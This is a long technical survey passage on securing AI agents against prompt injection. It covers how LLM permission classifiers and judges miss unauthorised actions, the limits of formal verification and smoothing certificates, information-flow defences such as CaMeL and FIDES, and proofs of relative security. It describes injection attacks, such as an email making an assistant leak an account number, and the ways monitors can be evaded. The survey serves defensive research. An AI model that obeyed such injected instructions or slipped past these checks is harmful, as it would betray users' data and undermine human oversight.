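Anthropic describes a case of this in Claude Code. The agent may try to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and that name may have come from an earlier command's output. The classifier never receives that output, so it cannot identify the folder. It blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder. This is safe, but it can interrupt legitimate work.

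The user's own restrictions can also disappear. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block the agent from uploading its changes, but condensing a long conversation can remove that message. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces.

Missing context matters most when the request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without specifying which ones. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of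 the legitimate ones. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks.

Giving the monitor more to read might seem to be the obvious remedy. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this on actions that three coding agents had proposed for the same 128 requests. They had nine models judge 143 unauthorised actions and 84 legitimate ones. They varied what the models received and whether the request stated exactly what the agent was allowed to change. The shares of unauthorised actions that the models missed were:

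| Information given to the judge | Original request | Request with stated limits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs added | 62% | 2% |
| Current facts about the targets also added | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, extra information did not reduce misses overall, but it reduced wrong blocks from 25% to 16%. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example, the agent might delete a colleague's files when the user was supposed to delete only their own. Showing the judge who owns the files doesn't help it catch this if the rule is missing from its input.

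The tool outputs helped the judges once the request stated the limits. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and only an earlier output may show whose job it is. With the limits stated, seeing the outputs reduced the share of unauthorised job cancellations that the judges missed from 60% to 4%.

Stating the limits reduced the miss rate of Claude Code's own classifier from 67% to 8% and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%, even though the classifier received no outputs. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users would have to write the limits themselves and might forget some.

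All the unauthorised actions in this experiment came from honest requests, and the tool outputs contained no text aimed at the judge. The improvement from 9% to 2% therefore measures the benefit of adding context but not the risk of doing so. An attacker who could write part of those outputs could again address the judge directly, which isolation is meant to prevent.

A developer can recover some of the context without passing on the raw text. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project has any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Ordinary code collects these facts, so a hostile web page cannot add an explanation to them.

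Anthropic credits changes of this kind with most of the improvement in a separate exercise with Apollo Research, where the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The method works only for facts that a developer has thought to collect. Checking the project's files, for example, would not reveal whether an account number on an invoice belongs to the supplier.

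## Could the judge model itself be formally verified?

All the scores given so far for prompted auditors come from tests. A developer who wanted a proof instead could treat the judge as a mathematical function and try to prove that no permitted change to a trace alters its verdict, though this would not show that the verdict is right. Researchers can prove properties of this kind for small neural networks, but not yet for networks close to the size of a deployed judge.

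### The property to prove

Let *J(x)* be the judge's verdict on a trace *x*, and let *N(x)* be the set of traces an attacker could make from *x* by a permitted change, such as adding up to 20 tokens to an email. The judge is robust at *x* if

*J(x′) = J(x) for every x′ in N(x)*

Half of this would be enough for an auditor. If the judge flags *x*, it should also flag every *x′*, so that no added text can remove the flag.

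A proof has to cover every member of *N(x)*, not just the ones a test tries. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings. Nobody can check these one by one, so a verifier has to reason about the whole set at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property. Showing that none exists proves the property.

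### Bounding each layer

The main method is bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input number and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer to the output. If the score for "flag" stays above the score for "allow" throughout the final ranges, the verdict cannot change for any input in the starting ranges.

The ranges become too wide to prove some true properties. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs *x₁* and *x₂* lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y₁ = x₁ + x₂* and *y₂ = x₁ − x₂*, and the next adds the results, which gives *z = 2x₁*. The true range of *z* is −2 to 2. A verifier that keeps only the ranges computes −2 to 2 for both *y₁* and *y₂*, and therefore −4 to 4 for *z*, because the ranges don't record that *y₁* and *y₂* depend on the same inputs. This verifier can't prove that *z* < 3, even though it is true.

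Better methods express each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which gives the exact answer here. They must still approximate nonlinear steps such as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the bounds are too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into one case where a ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not, and bounds each case separately. Splitting on *n* ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

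Verifiers still do well on networks of modest size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. But the competition's networks for classifying sentences have only about 4,000 parameters. Their input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence, and the verifier doesn't examine that model. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images and has a simpler structure than a language model. Some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change.

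The verifier must also be trusted. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

### The largest language models so far

Language models are harder to verify because of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so the verifier has to approximate at many more steps. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verification of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, is "at a very early stage". They verified models with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive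 or negative, and allowed a change to one word at a time. Their tighter bounds let them certify changes up to 3.6 times larger than the previous best method could.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied formal verification to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. To their knowledge, nobody had previously verified the final output of a language model this large. They tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input tokens all shift slightly. On 50 very short texts, their method certified 98% of predictions for the smallest shift and 40% for the largest.

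The two larger shifts are only about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original, so the result doesn't cover even a one-word change to an email. The result also isn't a strict proof, because part of the bound is estimated from 20 sampled shifts. Zhang and colleagues doubled the largest effect among those samples as a safety margin. When they multiplied it by 1.5 instead, the method certified two predictions that a targeted search then overturned.

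Llama 3.3 70B, one of the judges Meta tried for AlignmentCheck, has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and an agent's trace can run to thousands of tokens. The method already often fails on much smaller models. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues tried to certify only which token an early attention layer weighted most. They succeeded in 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

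*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes formal verification as impractical for models with billions of parameters, partly because it requires access to their weights. It proposes estimating robustness from random samples instead. This method scales to large models, but an attacker doesn't choose words at random, so a low failure rate on random changes is weak evidence about the worst case.

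Another way to handle a large model is to verify only its last step. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for three classifiers that detect toxic text, the largest built on Llama 3.1 8B. The language model turns a text into a list of numbers *x*, and the last step computes a score from the weighted sum *w·x + b*. For a box-shaped region, where each *xᵢ* lies between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*, the smallest possible sum is

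*Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b*

If this minimum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts and checked whether three classifiers would label every point inside as harmful. None did, with either one large box or several smaller ones. The Llama classifier failed even though it detected all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test. A mislabeled point may not correspond to any real text, but the classifiers also gave very low scores to some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes. A box around all the texts must fail if the classifier misses even one of them, so the single-box result partly reflects ordinary detection errors. Even a classifier that passed could miss new harmful texts, because the method doesn't verify that the language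 model places them inside the box.

### Randomised smoothing

Other methods give a guarantee without examining the model's internals. They run the model many times on altered versions of the input and combine the answers, so the proof doesn't depend on the model's size, though larger models need more compute.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for images in 2019, adds random noise to the input and returns the most frequent answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the smoothed classifier *g* as

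*g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ξ) = c]*

where *f* is the original classifier and *ξ* is Gaussian noise. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the others, *g* provably gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of *x*. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that tokens are discrete, so one can't add a little noise to them as one can to numbers. Smoothing for text therefore hides or replaces words at random. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks some words, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning and takes the most common verdict across the altered versions.

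A simple version shows why this is difficult for an auditor. Suppose the judge reads only *k* randomly chosen tokens from a trace of *n* tokens, and the final verdict is the majority over many such draws. An attacker can replace any *m* tokens. A draw contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

*q ≈ (1 − m/n)ᵏ*

In those draws the judge receives the same input as before, so the attacker can change the share of "flag" verdicts by at most *1 − q*. The majority is guaranteed to hold only if the original share was above ½ + (1 − *q*), which is impossible unless *q* is more than ½. For a trace of 10,000 tokens and an attacker who controls 200 of them, about the length of a short email, *k* can be at most 34, and a judge cannot tell from 34 scattered tokens whether an agent is still serving the user.

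Some certificates avoid this limit by assuming more about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proves a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt. The proof assumes that the attacker's added text rarely works once a certain number of its characters have changed. This is plausible for gibberish that a computer search has tuned character by character, but a plain English instruction usually still works with a few typos.

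*SMSR* (2026) uses a similar argument to protect an agent's long-term memory, but counts whole memory entries instead of tokens. The guarantee holds while the attacker controls only a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. Counting entries suits agents better because a planted entry counts once however long it is, but an attacker who can write many entries can exceed the limit.

### Erase-and-check

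*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a simpler method for filters that detect harmful requests. It addresses attacks that add up to *d* tokens to the end of a request the filter would flag, to make it look safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d*. It flags the request if the filter flags any version.

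One of the shortened versions must be exactly the original request. If the filter flags that version, erase-and-check also flags the altered request, whatever the attacker added. The proof requires only that the filter give the same answer to the same text, and Kumar and colleagues extend it to filters whose answers vary at random.

The filter was Llama 2 with a written prompt, so it closely resembles a prompted auditor. It detected 92% of harmful requests that had no added text, so its guaranteed detection rate with added text is also 92%. With up to 20 tokens erased, 97% of safe requests still passed.

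This guarantee increases false alarms, because a harmless text has to pass every check. Protecting against an ending of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If each has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the method flags about 19% of harmless inputs (1 − 0.99²¹). Llama 2 raised far fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, probably in part because its errors were not independent.

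An attacker who writes an email usually controls something in the middle of the trace, not its end. The method then has to erase every possible block. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, and at the two seconds per check seen in Meta's tutorial for AlignmentCheck, the costs are:

| Text the attacker may add | Checks | Time, one after another |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 42 seconds |
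| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 200,000 | 4.6 days |
| Up to two separate tokens anywhere | about 50 million | 3.2 years |

To flag no more than 1% of harmless traces after 200,000 independent checks, the judge would need a false positive rate of about one in 20 million per check. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of the shortened texts. This was faster and still worked well against the attack they tested, but it provides no guarantee.

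A developer could run fewer checks by erasing one whole tool result at a time. A trace with 20 tool results would need 21 checks, and the guarantee would cover a planted text of any length within one result. But if the agent has quoted that text in its reasoning, erasing the tool result doesn't remove the quotation.

The guarantee also doesn't cover safe prompts made to look harmful. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own requests. But erase-and-check makes it easier for an outsider to stop an agent's work with a false alarm, because it rejects a prompt if any one version of it is flagged.

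### A stable verdict and a correct one

A judge that answers "false" to every trace is perfectly robust but detects nothing. Erase-and-check preserves the flags a judge would have raised without the added text, but it guarantees nothing about attacks the judge would have missed without that text. AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in Meta's test. If erase-and-check were computationally feasible for it, the guarantee would cover that 83%, and the other 17% could still get through.

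Limiting how many tokens an attacker can change doesn't limit how much the meaning can change. For example, an attacker can replace a supplier's account number with their own by changing only a few tokens, and the right verdict on the payment then changes from "allow" to "block". A judge proven to give the same verdict on the original and altered traces must therefore be wrong about one of them.

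The certificates also compare traces in which the agent takes the same actions, whereas a successful injection changes the actions. Alice's assistant would normally summarise her email, but a planted instruction makes it send her account number to a stranger, and the rest of the trace may differ too. An auditor's verdict should differ between the two runs. Robustness therefore helps only against text meant to excuse an action that the judge would otherwise flag. A monitor that never receives the untrusted text already has this protection, however long that text is, as long as the proposed action stays the same.

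Proving that the judge's verdicts are correct would require a precise definition of when an action serves a user's request, and no such definition exists for requests in ordinary language. Kezins and colleagues face the same problem with "harmful behavior", so they define it by a set of examples.

Most researchers who want proofs about agents therefore verify the code around the model. That code is much smaller than the model, and developers can specify exactly what it should do. As with the small program that guards Alice's tools, they can prove that it does this without bounding billions of parameters or limiting what the attacker writes.

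## What can be proved by restricting an agent once it has read untrusted text?

Once the email arrives, the small program that guards Alice's tools stops the assistant from fetching web pages for the rest of the run. This prevents the theft but also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a weather forecast. Enforcement code can be more selective if it tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. This approach, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s and is the basis of two defences against prompt injection, CaMeL and FIDES.

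### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If *R₁* and *R₂* are the two sets of readers, the result has the readers

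*R = R₁ ∩ R₂*

In Alice's case, the account number is trusted, and only Alice may read it. The email is untrusted, and both Alice and the attacker may read it. A web address that combines the two is therefore untrusted, and only Alice may read it.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as making a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted.
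- Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

Either rule stops the injected fetch. The second rule alone would still let an attacker hijack the agent, but it would limit what the hijacked agent could reveal.

Labels are easy to track through ordinary code, but nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output. The safe choice is to give the output the most restrictive combination of all the labels in the prompt. A single untrusted email then makes every later decision untrusted, so under the first rule the agent can't take consequential actions for the rest of the conversation. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, it completed only 20% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, down from 93%. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

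### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the program needs a fact from an email, such as Bob's address, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

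An injection in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the email. But it can change the values the program extracts from the email. If the program sends a report to "Bob's address", for example, the attacker may be able to substitute their own address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that allows or denies the call based on its contents and labels.

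CaMeL has no formal proof, a limitation its original paper acknowledges, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. Dongol describes its security as argued by design. The argument is simple for the program's steps, but for the values of the variables, it depends on correct labels, suitable policies and an error-free interpreter.

CaMeL does very well at stopping attacks in AgentDojo, but reports conflict on how well it completes tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found no successful attacks in 629 cases, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (29.9%). The paper's own defence completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

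The test set-up may explain some of this difference. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but before the tool runs, CaMeL's planner has to write code that will handle the output. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify these formats, and researchers have to add them for CaMeL to achieve reasonable utility. A test without these additions would underestimate how useful CaMeL can be.

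*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. With MiMo-v2.5 as the model and the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility fell sharply. Nearly all the protection against those attacks therefore came from the labels and policies rather than from separating the two models.

With the checks off, two other attacks succeeded despite the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. CaMeL's original evaluation had a similar case, in which a document directed a payment, and CaMeL's designers say the system is not meant to stop such attacks. The only other success recorded in that evaluation was a scoring error, because AgentDojo's check wrongly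 counted the agent's quotation of hotel reviews as a completed attack.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

### FIDES: a plan made step by step

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets its planner choose each step after the previous one has finished. When a tool returns data whose label would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the data.

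Suppose a user wants the agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner can pass the emails along without reading them. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model writes one into another variable. An injection can still corrupt the summary but can't change who receives it.

Some requests require the planner to learn something from the emails. For example, a user might ask for a calendar entry if someone has requested a meeting. The planner then asks the quarantined model whether anyone has, and the software accepts only yes or no, so the planner receives a single bit of untrusted information. A policy can permit this because one bit is too little to contain an instruction. The sender can still influence whether an entry appears and what it contains, but cannot make the planner do something unrelated.

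Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the attack that had worked best against that model. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted a few successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and concluded that the attacks had failed or had done only what the policy allows.

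The checks reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed:

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Average utility across the four applications fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some tasks were lost because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are intentional. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right steps depend on data the agent reads along the way, and a policy that forbids payments based on untrusted text has to block many of them.

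No attacks succeeded, partly because of how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injection tasks targeted it, so the labels covered every place where the benchmark's attacks could appear. Developers don't have a list of every place where an attack could appear in their own systems. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), any tool that a developer forgets to label is treated as trusted and public. If that tool reads web pages, an attacker's text enters the conversation labeled as trusted.

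When an action violates the policy, the framework can also ask a person to approve it instead of refusing it. The guarantee then depends on that person's judgement, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Why noninterference is too strong

The classic definition of secrecy in computer systems is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system has this property if any two runs that differ only in their secret data look identical to an outsider.

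Noninterference rules out many useful agents. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with Alice's availability. The reply depends on her private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as she intended. FIDES doesn't enforce noninterference. Costa and colleagues point out that doing so would essentially forbid an agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading anything secret.

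They prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for their model of the agent loop. It covers secret data that the agent copies or computes into an output, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Dongol shows the gap with a small agent that has CaMeL-style labels. The agent gives a quarantined model both Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the label check allows either message. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, which reveals one bit about them to the attacker. CaMeL has a strict mode that should prevent this by also labelling values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol's framework doesn't yet include that mode.

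Another option is declassification, in which a developer writes rules for what each task may release. Alice's assistant could be allowed to release her calendar but nothing else. However, every task needs its own rules, and the rules don't distinguish what the task itself reveals from what an injection adds.

### Relative security

Dongol's solution is to compare the agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The model still reads the text as data, so it can summarise an email or recognise a meeting request.

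Let *view(s, e)* be everything the attacker observes when Alice's secret is *s* and the attacker sends email *e*. An agent reveals a difference between two secrets *s₁* and *s₂* if some email makes their views differ:

*view(s₁, e) ≠ view(s₂, e)*

Let *D* be the set of all pairs of secrets that the real agent lets an attacker tell apart in this way, and *D₀* the corresponding set for the reference agent. Noninterference requires *D* to be empty. Relative security requires only

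*D ⊆ D₀*

An injection therefore cannot let an attacker tell apart two secrets that the attacker could not already tell apart without it. The reference agent's behaviour defines what the task may reveal, so no separate release policy is needed.

Alice's account number could be 1111 or 2222. Without a fence, the same malicious email makes her assistant request a different web address for each number, so the attacker can tell them apart. The reference agent never requests a web page when summarising an email, so the attacker sees nothing. The pair of numbers therefore belongs to *D* but not to *D₀*, so the assistant is not relatively secure.

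Dongol calls a monitor a fence if it revokes tools when untrusted text arrives, as the toy program does. A fence denies the injected request, so the attacker sees nothing for either number.

Relative security does not count every obeyed injection as a breach. Suppose an email contains an injected instruction to send the calendar, and the calendar assistant obeys even though nobody has asked for a meeting. The attacker could have obtained the same calendar by sending a genuine meeting request, so the injection reveals nothing new and does not violate relative security. Now suppose the assistant's memory also contains a password reset code from another task, and an injection makes it include the code in its reply. This violates relative security, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send the code.

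The comparison can be too lenient. Suppose an agent lets people guess a four-digit PIN and replies only "right" or "wrong". For any two PINs, guessing one of them tells the two apart, so every pair belongs to *D₀*. An injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN would count as secure, although an outsider would otherwise need up to 9,999 guesses to find it. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input cannot be chosen to fit the secrets. Under this version, the injection that discloses the PIN counts as insecure.

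### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under the following conditions:

1. At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can make the model call.
2. Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
3. Each time the model obeys an injection, it makes a single tool call. The call may include any secret in the agent's memory.
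4. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The schedule can be anything, but it cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
5. The run is finite. If it may continue forever, the model must be fair, which means that it cannot keep obeying injections without end.

The attacker in this theorem sees the content and order of the messages that reach them, but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between consecutive untrusted reads, so it doesn't cover secrets that an attacker could infer just from the number of messages. Dongol proves a version for an attacker who observes timing, but it requires that the plan's own choice of steps not depend on the secrets.

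The proof runs the real agent and the reference agent side by side. When the real agent makes an injected call, the reference agent waits. The fence has already revoked the tool, so the monitor denies the call without any visible effect, and the two agents stay at the same point in the plan. Every other step is the same for both. The proof therefore requires that, throughout the run, the monitor denies the revoked tools whenever the model's prompt contains untrusted text. The induction for Alice's toy program established essentially the same fact. Dongol proves the part about the monitor separately, so it doesn't have to be proved again for each plan. The side-by-side proof also gives uniform relative security.

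The third condition excludes injections that make the model carry out several steps. For example, an injection could overwrite a variable with a secret, which the agent's own planned message would then send to the attacker. The fence would not stop this because the call is part of the plan. Dongol extends the theorem to multi-step injections if a sandbox discards their changes to memory and the fence also covers any reads they attempt.

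### Where the fence goes

A plan can also raise the fence itself, through a command that locks the tool for sending messages. Its position then matters:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Data already in memory |
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The new secret as well |

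The middle fence can fail even though the agent locks the tool before it reads the secret. The agent's memory may already contain data from an earlier session, and the model can follow instructions in the email before the tool is locked.

An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the prompt, the model can follow instructions in that email and send out newly read data. Dongol's session fence restores the tools only when the agent starts a new session with an empty prompt.

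The guarantee can fail if untrusted text carries over from an earlier session. In 2024, Rehberger reported that injected instructions could persist in ChatGPT's long-term memory and affect later conversations. In Dongol's model, this attack defeats a fence that treats the memory as safe. The guarantee holds again if the fence treats loading the memory as an untrusted read and also revokes the tool for writing to it.

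A fence also blocks legitimate uses of the revoked tools. The calendar assistant can't answer a meeting request if reading the request removes its ability to send email. Relative security doesn't capture this failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either.

The reply can still be sent if the user approves its exact content. If Alice only gives permission for one message, an injection can use that permission to send something else first, and the monitor then blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text, that reply is eventually sent and no other message is, as long as the model is fair. An attacker who observes timing may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text, because an injected copy of the reply would arrive slightly early.

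### The Isabelle proof and its exclusions

Dongol formalised the theory in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, with proofs or disproofs of relative security for 25 example agents. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. Isabelle cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended, so Dongol compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its formal version.

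Some of the 25 verdicts apply to every injection that fits the model, but others apply only to the injection in the example. The verdict on the calendar assistant applies only to its example. This limit matters for the reset code, because a different instruction could cause a real leak. For each insecure agent, the disproof provides a concrete test with two secrets and one attacker input that distinguishes them.

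Dongol's framework makes worst-case assumptions about the model, so it classifies spotlighting as insecure. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and asks the model not to follow instructions in it, but a model could ignore the marks. The defence would be secure with a model that always respected them, but the proof cannot establish that a real model does.

Several kinds of agents and attacks fall outside the framework:

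- It doesn't cover hijacking that reveals nothing, such as an unauthorised payment.
- It requires a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. If the model chooses every call as it goes along, as in Codex, there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.
- It doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.
- It assumes that the planner is correct and leaves out systems with several agents.

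The second exclusion applies to many agents in use, but developers can still prove simpler properties about them. For example, the toy proof about Alice's assistant doesn't require a fixed plan. It establishes that one tool stays blocked, but it doesn't rule out other leaks caused by an injection.

### Actions as well as leaks

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) addresses the first exclusion. It defines relative integrity, which concerns what an attacker can make an agent do. The record of each run lists the trusted inputs and the agent's actions in order. If the attacker's text can change this record, the reference agent must be able to produce the changed record from the same trusted inputs, though it may read different untrusted text.

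Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the email also contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000. The reference agent makes only one payment whatever the invoice says, so an agent that makes both payments violates relative integrity. An agent that obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also violates it.

Leaks and unauthorised actions can occur separately. In one of AgentDojo's banking attacks, an agent makes an extra payment to the attacker but reveals no secret, so relative security holds and relative integrity fails. In EchoLeak, a reported attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email caused the assistant to place private data in the address of an image in its answer. In Dongol's model, such images are a normal part of the assistant's answers, so an honest email could lead to the same image request, and relative integrity holds. Relative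 security fails because the attacker learns the data.

An agent can satisfy both properties and still be unsafe. Dongol describes a support desk where a language model compares a customer's email with a secret credential before releasing an order. Someone who knows the credential can get the order from the reference agent, and someone who doesn't can use the agent to test guesses. An injection that persuades the model to accept any customer therefore adds no new action and no new distinction between secrets. But it gives the attacker the order without the credential, and no single email to the reference agent would do that for every customer.

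Dongol calls the property that rules this out relative robustness. It requires relative integrity, and the same reference runs must reproduce both the leak and the accompanying actions. The support desk satisfies this property if ordinary code, rather than the model, compares the credential. The problem has occurred in recorded games from Tensor Trust, in which players protect accounts with prompts. One 18-character input gained access to 43 accounts that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these 43 as examples, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

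The fence theorem extends to relative integrity and relative robustness under the same conditions. The later paper also compares other defences, using one small agent for each:

| Defence | Adds no leak | Adds no action | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock tools after reading a secret | No | No | No |
| Allow only one fixed web address | Yes | No | No |
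| Approve one use of a tool | No | No | No |
| Approve the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual LLM without labels | No | Yes | No |
| Dual LLM with labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dual-LLM agent with labels satisfies all three properties only because its monitor also blocks the honest reply, which the quarantined model wrote with access to Alice's notes. The result for exact approval requires a fair model.

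A fence would also stop the extra payment in the banking attack, but it would block payment of the legitimate bill. If the monitor instead allows payments only to the user's known billers, the agent can pay the bill but can't pay an attacker whose account isn't on the list. An injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

Relative integrity doesn't protect against every fraudulent invoice. If an injected instruction changes the payee from Bob to Mallory, the agent makes one payment, to Mallory. The reference agent would do the same with an ordinary invoice that named Mallory, so the injection gives the attacker no new power. In Dongol's terms, the weakness is in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names, so a developer has to fix it there.

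## What can be proved by checking each action against a formal policy?

To limit the damage from a false invoice, a developer can set rules for payments, such as a daily cap on how much the agent may send. Checking these rules doesn't require a fixed plan, so it also works for agents like Codex that choose each step as they go.

### The check before each action

The agent must first state its action in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and a value for each argument. Ordinary code turns this into a logical statement and tests it against the rules and a record of what has happened so far. The action runs only if it passes. Otherwise the agent gets a refusal and can propose another action.

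Suppose an agent may send at most £1,000 a day. It has already sent £700 and now proposes to send another £400. If *T* is the total after the transfer, the checker has to test these statements together:

*sent = 700*

*T = sent + 400*

*T ≤ 1,000*

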